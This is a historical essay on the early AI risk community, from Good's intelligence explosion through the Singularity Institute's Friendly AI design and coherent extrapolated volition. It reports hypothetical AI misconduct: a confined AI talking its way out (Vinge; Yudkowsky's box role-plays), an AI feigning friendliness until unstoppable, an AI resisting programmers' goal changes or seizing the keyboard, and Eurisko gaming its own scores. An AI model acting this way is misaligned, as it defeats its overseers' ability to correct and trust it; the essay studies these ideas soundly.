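# The Founding Era of the AI Risk Community, 2000 to 2013

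## The people, mailing lists and ideas of the late 1990s

The AI risk community is a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who believe that machines smarter than people could end human history, and try to make that less likely. It formed between 2000 and 2013, mostly outside universities. Two small organizations were central to it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit, started in 2000 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. Their readers gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

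The founders inherited their central argument, which dates from 1965. By 1993 a science-fiction writer had given the idea a name and a predicted date. By 2000 several of the people who would act on it had spent years debating one another on an email list for technological optimists.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not an AGI because it could only play chess. A superintelligence is more capable than an AGI needs to be. Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and deliberately left open what it would be made of. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition in its history of the field. The goal system is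 the part of an AI that determines which outcomes it pursues and how lesser goals derive from greater ones. For example, a chess program whose final goal is checkmate acquires the lesser goal of protecting its queen.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The paper became famous for an argument only a few lines long.

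Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and these could repeat the process. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

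Good's definition supports the first step of his argument, because a machine that beats humans at everything also beats them at machine design. But it doesn't guarantee that each generation can improve on itself by enough to keep the process going, and the later dispute over the speed of an explosion centred on that gap. The argument is therefore not "a simple and elegant proof", as an account published by Gizmodo calls it. Turing had also expected machines to overtake people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes him in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually to take control. Good added a mechanism and, in half a sentence, the proviso about docility that occupied the Singularity Institute for most of its existence.

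### Vinge, Kurzweil and the word "Singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-backed symposium. On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed use of the idea to a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine.

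Vinge saw four routes to intelligence above the human level: computers that "awake", large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that person and machine amount to one mind, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the last depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that it would speed up progress, and he saw no reason why that progress would not produce still greater minds at shorter intervals. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, he noted, while humans can run the test in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge thought existing models of the future would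 fail beyond that point, so he called it a "singularity", the word mathematicians and physicists use for places where a quantity becomes infinite.

Vinge then looked for ways out and found few. One possibility was that the machines would never be built. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might level off before they caught up. He thought laws would not help, because every advance in automation brings military and economic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also expected confinement to fail. He compared it to locking a person in a house with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. Building rules of conduct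 into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the more capable version. He considered human extinction a possible outcome.

Vinge's reasoning about confinement and competition holds up better than his predicted timeline, which he based on a single hardware trend. He admitted that developing the software would probably involve many false starts.

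The inventor Ray Kurzweil, later a regular presence at the Singularity Summit conferences, used the word "Singularity" in a different sense from Vinge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next and so grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His Singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of this growth curve. Growth stays finite and looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the event as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology, and predicted it for 2045. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the Singularity and rapid change a consequence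 of them, while Kurzweil started from exponential growth. Kurzweil also expected the new intelligence to remain part of human civilization, not to become a separate rival that could defeat humans.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clear up the ambiguity in Vinge's concept of the singularity. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment; thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open email debate followed. Bostrom's comment separated three claims that Vinge had run together: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would appear, and that nobody could predict anything beyond that point. He doubted the third, pointing out that if it were true, no one would have any reason to steer towards a good outcome. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it unless they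 made a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible in one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build it. His comment shifted attention from the date of the event to the superintelligence's goals, which remained the focus afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing on the Singularity Institute's blog, sorted uses of the word "singularity" into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He argued that the modest versions of these views support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that the world after superintelligence is predictable and that superintelligence will not change the pace. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge's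 own essay quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who reported that John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Outsiders were less interested in the distinctions. According to Burden and colleagues, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened the belief to the Christian Rapture.

### The Extropians and their successors

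Most of this argument took place among the Extropians. The philosopher Max More and T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and its declared subjects included libertarian politics, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. The study describes the typical subscriber to the group's email list as a young, well-educated American man. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on the programmers, philosophy graduates and researchers crowded into a flat in Culver City, California, with More, a 30-year-old from Bristol, as the prime mover. The group's name reverses "entropy", the tendency towards decay. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality, growth and several other desirable qualities, and extropianism as the philosophy of increasing it.

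Extropianism was one branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, wrote that transhumanism's central move was to reject the assumption, common to nearly all political thought, that human nature is constant. The role of politics in extropianism was a sensitive subject. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, told the list that extropians were transhumanists who also favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, a society of markets without a state. More objected that the Principles had never required even libertarianism, and the next day Bostrom apologized for the error. At the time of this exchange, Bostrom was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan a British association. In 1998 Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist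 Association, an international body without extropianism's political reputation.

Subscribers to the Extropians list originally paid to join and agreed not to copy messages elsewhere. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) was horrified to learn from another member that nobody had archived the list's early years, and he compared the loss to the burning of a great library. Claims about who thought of what before 1996 therefore rest largely on memory.

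Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, announced a restricted mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians* for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He wrote that the Extropians had drawn repeated complaints about too little practical discussion, a lack of participants with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. His charter admitted people for their time, brains, influence or money, and because brains were in oversupply, it relaxed the standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. It also banned discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, apart from brief references, although within a few years Yudkowsky's main subject would be which values to give a machine.

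SL4, the list that lasted, followed in February 2000. By that March, Greg A (2000) was using it to discuss automated telephone assistants, in reply to a member's post about a *Washington Post* article. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale devised by Yudkowsky. He explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measures which technologies a person can contemplate calmly, and complained that everyone used it to say what excited them. SL4 had a moderator and favored advanced topics over going through the basics again. Relations with the parent group stayed good. When SL4 held its first live chat in 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) thanked More's Extropy Institute in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* for the use of its server.

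### Who they were around 2000

Yudkowsky had left school to teach himself and held no degree. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute and became its research fellow. Bostrom had degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and the two often corresponded (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Anders Sandberg, another Swede on the Extropians list, was a computational neuroscientist interested in copying human minds into computers. Bostrom later hired him at FHI.

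Hanson spent the late 1990s as a health-policy scholar at Berkeley and became the group's regular sceptic about sudden change. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) complained that the debate kept turning into lists of possibilities that no one examined closely. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract, and needed a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. They were still having a version of this argument ten years later.

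Ben Goertzel was a mathematician whose company, Intelligenesis, was developing an AI called Webmind. Yudkowsky's 1999 charter offers Webmind as a sample topic for comment. Goertzel kept some distance from the Extropians. In *The Extropian Creed*, he credited them with one of the livelier communities online, but he also reproduced an exchange in which the roboticist Hans Moravec compared people at the bottom of the economic ladder to failed strains of reptile. Goertzel wrote that extropianism, put that way, began to look "dangerous and weird".

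### The later criticism

Two decades later, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a similar charge against the whole lineage. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) treats transhumanism, extropianism, the rationalist community and several related movements as one ideology with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The paper argues that the race to build AGI continues that project and harms people who are already marginalized.

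The best-known piece of evidence is an email that Bostrom, aged 23, sent to the Extropians list in 1996. As an example of a blunt style he admired, he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, said that he believed it, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the sentence. He says he apologized within a day. Torres found the email some 26 years later, and in January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with a new apology. Ough quotes him repudiating "this disgusting email" and blaming unequal access to education, nutrients and health care for some disparities in cognitive capacity. Bostrom added that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres and other critics cited the email and the apology as support for their case, and some of Bostrom's own staff disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended him, investigated,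 and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

That finding answers a charge against one man, but the critics' historical claim is broader, and Moravec's remark shows that contempt for the supposedly less able appeared in more than one message. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) instead traces transhumanism to a human desire for new capacities that is as old as the species. Both accounts bear on whose interests the early community had in mind, but not on whether Good's argument is sound. Good had published it 23 years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

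| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good publishes the intelligence-explosion argument |
| 1988 | More and Morrow launch *Extropy* |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his Singularity essay |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association; Hanson runs the debate on Vinge |
| 2000 | SL4 opens in February; the Singularity Institute starts later in the year |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
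| 2006 | Overcoming Bias and the Singularity Summits begin |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI on 30 January |

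## Friendly AI and the founding of the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute began as an attempt to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, and its first mission statement was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The self-improving part came from a design Yudkowsky had been circulating since 1998. Friendly AI, a newer idea, is his term for AI whose goals keep its actions beneficial to humans however capable it becomes. In June 2001 he published a design for it more than 200 pages long.

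### A plan to build the AI first

In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky posted 210 kilobytes of a document on "seed AI" that he described as about half complete. The document began as a reply to Max More, who had challenged the claim that an AI at the human level would go on to surpass it, but it grew too long for an email. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, a seed AI starts out worse than people at designing machines. It understands its own source code, rewrites it to become a little more capable, and uses that gain to make the next revision.

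A program less intelligent than its programmers has to improve on their work. Yudkowsky suggested that it could do so with a "codic cortex", a built-in sense for code. People have a visual cortex but no equivalent for code, so they write programs the way a blind painter would paint, one pixel at a time. *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced a new version with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Hal Finney, another list member, asked what exactly the cortex would do and how powerful it would be. Billy Brown found none of the answers informative and offered his own, which was that an AI without the cortex would have to write code as people do, thinking consciously about every step. Brown had explained why such a sense would be useful, but nobody had explained how to build one.

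Yudkowsky set out the strategy in a separate document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he released on 1 January 2000. He aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, not because of rival AI projects. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it arrived first. He considered 2010 the probable deadline, not the most likely date.

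Yudkowsky argued that no single project had the resources to write a mind, so he proposed creating an industry that would do most of the work. A free AI architecture called Aicore would first help ordinary companies write and debug software. Other programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis, and the profits would attract more people and computing power. Later versions would lead to a compiler that could optimize itself and finally to a seed AI on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit would coordinate the effort. He guessed that setting one up with legal status and a board, but no income, would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. He also wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground, if governments interfered.

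The message that announced the plan, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), includes a contents list with no heading on the AI's values. The AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". The 1998 document had a heading called "No Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules against harming people that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had spent at least a year or two relying entirely on the possibility that morality is objective. If it is, a clever enough mind might discover the right goals for itself, and its makers can leave the choice to it.

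Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, who had met on the Extropians list, set up the institute in Atlanta, and the Atkinses supplied much of its early money. Yudkowsky soon marked large parts of the plan as obsolete because he now believed that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI without an industry behind it. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, he said the institute was also starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

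The institute did start one component of the plan, a programming language called Flare. It would represent programs, data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach new labels to anything. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and called his description "aggravated vaporware". In 2001 Adrian Tymes objected on the Extropians list that the plan credited Flare with solving problems, although nobody could see the specifications to check. Brian Atkins replied that only documents on the institute's site were sure to be current.

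The open-source Flare project opened on 23 July 2001, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted Wikipedia article. Two weeks later, in *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the SL4 list that Flare was a tool and would not shape the seed AI. The first milestone for the AI was to get its parts working in isolation. The second was to get them working together to produce a single thought, with the programmers specifying every step in advance. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003 and never built the AI.

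Yudkowsky set out the theory behind those parts in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and then in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007. He divided the mind into five layers, from bottom to top: code, senses (which might include a sense for code), concepts abstracted from sensory experience, thoughts built out of concepts, and deliberation, which solves problems through chains of thoughts. He thought earlier AI researchers had failed because they tried to write the upper layers directly, for example by giving a program a symbol with a suggestive name and no experience behind it. The theory describes what each layer contributes to the next but does not specify the algorithms.

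### Why confinement and false beliefs would fail

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) made conservative assumptions, as engineers do when they design a bridge for more and heavier traffic than anyone expects. He assumed that an AI would go from modest beginnings to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would control its own nanotechnology, and that its makers would have no second chance after a serious error. He also thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome.

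Under these assumptions, a safeguard can't depend on the AI remaining weak, ignorant or locked up. Vinge had already argued that a confined AI would talk its way out, and in role-plays in 2002 and 2005 Yudkowsky played such an AI and persuaded some of the people playing its guards to release it. But in the 2001 design, his main concern was self-modification. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by the value of their discoveries. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat responded by preventing the program from changing a small part of its code. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI, but that an AI that redesigns itself would eventually revise every part and keep only those it saw a reason for. He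 wanted safeguards that the AI would rebuild if someone deleted them.

Deceiving the AI fails because it learns from evidence. If programmers say they are 99% certain but are right only 80% of the time, the AI learns to read "99%" as 80%. A deliberate lie about something fundamental does more damage, because once the AI discovers it, everything else the programmers have said becomes suspect, including their assurance that they can be trusted.

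Yudkowsky thought people looked for ways to restrain an AI because they expected it to resent its orders, as a human would. He called this the "adversarial attitude". He argued that resentment and selfishness are products of evolution, and that a designed mind would not acquire them just by being intelligent. This is a reason not to expect rebellion, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the AI's goals. He accepted that an AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful to stop. To help detect such deception, he described a "flight recorder" that would log every input with exact timing, so that programmers could reconstruct any past state of the AI and look for the moment it decided to hide something, though he doubted that the institute could afford one.

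### A single supergoal

Yudkowsky used "supergoal" for something an AI wants for its own sake. In his "cleanly causal" goal system, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and every other goal amounts to a belief that some action will probably lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky ruled out making self-improvement a second supergoal with its own weight, even if the programmers want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. The programmers want the AI to improve because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more, so the AI should want to improve for the same reason. It would then see no value in an improvement that would make it harmful, and would not need a prohibition to outweigh its desire to improve.

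The link has to hold in each particular case. If curiosity usually leads to discoveries, and discoveries usually help people, the AI will generally value curiosity. It will still give no value to a line of research that cannot help anyone.

Yudkowsky based his provisional account of the content of Friendliness on what individuals want. The AI should avoid causing pain, death or alteration that a person has not chosen, and should try to fulfil people's requests. In the most extreme version, the "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence would manage all the matter in human space as an operating system manages a computer, and nobody could harm anyone else without permission. He considered this list of dos and don'ts the smaller part of the problem. He thought programmers would certainly get some of it wrong, so the AI had to be able to recover from their errors.

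### What happens when a programmer misstates the goal

Yudkowsky tested the design on a deliberately silly case. A programmer tells a new AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

If an AI takes its goals to be correct by definition, its programmers can't change them by objecting. If they try to delete one of its three goals, the AI should, by its present standards, stop them, because otherwise its future self will pursue only two of the things it now wants. Adding a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the AI's goals doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would then propose to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

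Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its stated goal as its best current description of something outside itself, and that description may be wrong. The programmer's statements are then evidence about Friendliness, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. He called these statements "programmer affirmations" and proposed that the AI weigh them using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

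In his numerical illustration, the AI starts out 90% confident that some action is Friendly. Of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is therefore Friendly in 90,000. The AI also has expectations about what the programmer would type in each kind of world:

| The programmer types | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly, given what the programmer typed |
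|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

In Yudkowsky's example, a single objection from the programmer takes the AI from 90% confidence that an action is Friendly to 99.9% confidence that it isn't. The change is so large because the AI expects the programmer to object to a Friendly action in only nine worlds out of 90,000. Yudkowsky chose the proportions for illustration, and said of a matching example that he had pulled the numbers out of a hat.

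The AI's remaining doubt about its description of Friendliness gives it a motive to keep the programmers able to correct it. If an outcome has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the outcome has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI can do better by learning more from the programmers' corrections.

So far the AI knows that the programmers' statements are reliable, but not how the programmers arrive at them. "Shaper/anchor semantics" adds a model of the causes behind those statements. A shaper is anything that produces or alters a moral belief, such as a principle of equality, a dislike of arbitrary exceptions, or hatred. The AI learns to trust some shapers and discount others. When a programmer reaches a bad conclusion by combining a sound principle with a factual mistake, the AI can keep the principle, correct the fact and work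 out the conclusion again. Anchors are for cases where the programmers feel that something is wrong but can't fully explain why. The AI takes their unease as a sign of a reason it hasn't found yet, and looks for it. If told to love its parents, such an AI would ask why people say this to children, and would find no reason to make copies.

Mistakes in the design itself, including the theory of shapers, need a different remedy, called "causal validity semantics". An AI with this feature sees itself as the end of a causal chain that runs from the programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to its code. Someone who means to type "friendly" and finds a stray "q" in the word deletes it because they didn't intend it. The AI should likewise correct a bug, a bit flipped by radiation or a bad theory of goals, rewriting itself as its makers should have written it. In June 2002 Yudkowsky summarized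 the idea for SL4 readers as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." With this feature, the AI in the example agrees to change its goals, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

Injunctions, which supply the missing caution, are rules that the AI follows even when its calculation in a particular case favours breaking them, like a traveller's habit of leaving early for the airport. An ethical injunction has no exceptions, because an AI that thinks it has found one is probably mistaken. Yudkowsky's main example was a rule against hiding thoughts from the programmers. In the last version of the story, the AI remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before, weighs the ten seconds it would lose by asking against the damage it might do otherwise, and asks first.

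That AI has also been through "wisdom tournaments", in which it solves a problem and then imagines facing it again without the knowledge that helped, perhaps with unreliable hardware, false information or an instinct to kill. The aim is to find general habits of thought that would have kept it Friendly anyway. Yudkowsky recognized that a simulated hostile AI is still a hostile AI, and he regarded a software sandbox as one small barrier to its escape. His best idea was for the real AI to watch every thought of its simulated "shadowself" and halt it at the first sign of trouble, but he wrote that he wasn't quite sure how to get around the problem. His design therefore needs confinement for part of the AI's education, even though he rejected it as a way to control the AI.

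### What the design left out

The figures in the table depend on the AI's belief that its programmers are reliable, and it got that belief from the programmers. This does little harm for ordinary facts, because the AI can test what the programmers say against the world, but it can't test their statements about Friendliness that way. Yudkowsky called the circularity real and irreducible but not fatal. He also noted that it limits how much the AI can trust its programmers. If the AI has independent grounds for a 0.2% chance that they are badly deluded about their own reliability, their statements alone can't make it more than 99.8% confident of anything.

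A deeper problem is how to make the AI's idea of Friendliness refer to something outside itself, which the rest of the design depends on. Yudkowsky conceded that a program with "probabilities" attached to its goals might just be one whose goals grow stronger or weaker when someone types. Its real target would be the typing, so it would have a reason to take over the keyboard. He described at length how an AI with external reference should behave, but gave no algorithm that would produce that behavior.

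Yudkowsky thought that reasoning about shapers requires high intelligence and might not yet be useful when a rapid rise to superintelligence first became possible. By his own worst-case assumptions, the AI could begin that rise before it could correct its makers' moral errors. Causal validity rests on the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. An AI that traces causes back far enough reaches a universe with no minds and nothing to confer validity. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use the moral reasoning it had learned from people to decide where the regress stops, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

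In *SIAI critique*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the institute's conception of AI. He argued that Bayesian reasoning isn't enough for intelligence, and that reasoning has to emerge from learning, through sensory experience and reinforcement. He also argued that an analysis of safe AI has to start from an adequate model of intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to learn, but he left the learning mechanism to his general theory of mind, which the institute had not turned into a working system.

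In another SL4 message of June 2002, Yudkowsky said he had never meant to create a theory with "key dependencies". He wanted a strategy that would work despite anything he could imagine going wrong. Overlapping safeguards help when faults are independent, but these faults were not, because every safeguard required an AI that already understood human intentions well enough to use it. The institute had no such AI to test them on.

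The 2001 design also assumed a good deal of moral agreement. Yudkowsky expected that if two people each taught an AI with the complete design, and both wanted the result not to depend on the teacher, the two AIs would quite probably end up identical. He changed his mind about the dangers of AI in 2002 and 2003, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) then replaced his account of what Friendliness is. He later called his work from before about 2002 obsolete.

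## Coherent extrapolated volition and the question of whose values

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in September 2008. He called his younger selves "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001" and used them as bad examples. The essays are recollections, and he warned that his memory of the period was poor, but his surviving messages to mailing lists confirm the early part of the story.

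### The belief that a superintelligence would find the right goals

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence. The argument starts from the possibility that life has no meaning. In that case every outcome has a utility (a numerical value) of zero and no choice is better than any other, so this possibility doesn't affect the decision. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *D* be how much better it would then be to build a superintelligence. The expected gain from building one is *pD* + (1 − *p*) × 0. If *D* is positive, the gain is positive for any *p* above zero, however small.

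He took *D* to be positive because philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find the meaning of life and a greater mind might succeed. He replied to critics who said the machine would wipe out humanity that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and they had no grounds for telling him to stop.

He had assumed, without noticing, that reasoning able to compel any mind would be the same thing people mean by "right", so a machine that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He later came to think this assumption was false. Without it, a superintelligence could understand what people call right and still have no motive to act on it.

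Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, had already pointed out that the argument allowed for goals having objective value or no value at all, but not for goals that matter only to the person who holds them.

Other texts of the time show how far the belief went. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". That December he told the Extropians list that nobody knew what would follow the creation of smarter minds, but that creating them was probably better than waiting for humans to blow themselves up. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system. He wrote that billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure", because most supporters wanted to share the Singularity widely. In *Dreams of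 Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted to serve "the ultimate good" and hoped it would include endless growth for every human being, but he left that to the machine.

### Two steps away from it

Yudkowsky took the first step in September 2000, when he wrote in a message that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no meaning of life. The same month, Hal Finney argued on the list that a system that "chooses its own goals" seems contradictory, because choosing requires already having some ranking of the options. The date fits Yudkowsky's 2004 account, in which he wrote that he had made his mistake at sixteen and had taken until twenty to admit there was a problem.

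At this stage Yudkowsky treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, according to LessWrong's summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of his 2008 essays. He still doubted that a superintelligence could spend its powers on something as pointless as paperclips.

The second step came out of a science-fiction story. As Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. For the story he invented a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen, which led him to look for what all three had in common. He called it an "optimization process", meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI of this kind needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. If someone replaces the utility function, the same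 machinery steers towards a different future, so an AI's skill at reaching its goal does nothing to make the goal a good one. He then saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky dates this to "late 2002" in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the essays, puts the final step in 2003. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure of the years or the order of events, and says people who were there have already corrected him once.

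He concluded that he had to stop, say "I'm not ready", and write no code until he knew it was safe. He thought this lowered his standing with other AGI researchers, who respected people who had a program, or at least a startup that would write one once it had funding. The institute's cancellation of Flare in 2003 fits this account, although Burden and colleagues find it unclear when the institute turned from building AI to safety. The institute had not given up building AI by 2004. In that year's paper, Yudkowsky still imagined raising the money, assembling a team and starting a superintelligence before someone less careful did, but he now put the safety problem ahead of the programming.

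### What the 2004 paper proposes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is about what a Friendly AI should try to do. Yudkowsky thought deciding this was easier than making an AI do what its makers intended. If programmers train an AI to make people smile, he warned, it may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky rejected lists of moral principles for two reasons. First, he argued, human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, so an AI given ten commandments would ignore everything they left out, and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Second, the list's author might be wrong. Goertzel and Hibbard had other proposals, but Yudkowsky said he knew of no plan but his own that included a way out if its principles proved mistaken.

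His alternative starts from the difference between a decision and a "volition". Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A and his volition is B. Extrapolation is the step from one to the other. The AI models a person's mind and works out what that person would want after certain changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
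- They think faster or longer, and find a simpler way to get what they are after.
- They are more the person they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred, the murder drops out of his volition.
- They have "grown up farther together" with everyone else, because people form their values in company.

Three quantities describe how far the AI can rely on its extrapolation of a person's wishes. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got the banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. *Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It depends on the strength and clarity of those wishes as well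 as the number of people who share them, so a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

Suppose that three villagers disagree about damming their river. Ana wants the dam because the wells are running dry. Ben fishes and wants the river left alone. Carl opposes the dam because he can't stand Ana. A vote today defeats the dam and leaves the village short of water. The AI knows that the dam would silt up within a few years and that one deeper well would supply everybody. It also knows that Carl is ashamed of his grudge. It extrapolates their wishes about the water, and about a second matter, whether to let visitors fish in the river:

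| Villager | Wish today | Extrapolated wish about water | Extrapolated wish about visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Build the dam | Dig the deeper well | Let them in |
| Ben | No dam | Dig the deeper well | Keep them out |
| Carl | No dam, to spite Ana | Dig the deeper well | Could go either way (spread) |

The villagers' wishes cohere on the well, which none of them had asked for, so the AI has grounds to help with it. It should leave the choice about the visitors open and wait for the villagers to decide.

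Yudkowsky called the program that extrapolates humanity's volition an "initial dynamic", because it runs first and may not last. Its most important task is to work out what program humanity would want in its place. If the answer were a bill of rights, a different AI or no AI at all, the first program would write the replacement or shut down. The programmers therefore need a procedure good enough to find that answer, but they can be wrong about ethics without making their errors permanent.

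### Would wishes agree, and who decides how to extrapolate them?

Yudkowsky thought arguments about what the AI would decide were entertaining but useless, so he charged for them. Members who wanted to speculate about this on SL4 had to donate to the institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity. They could still point out problems for free, and they found several.

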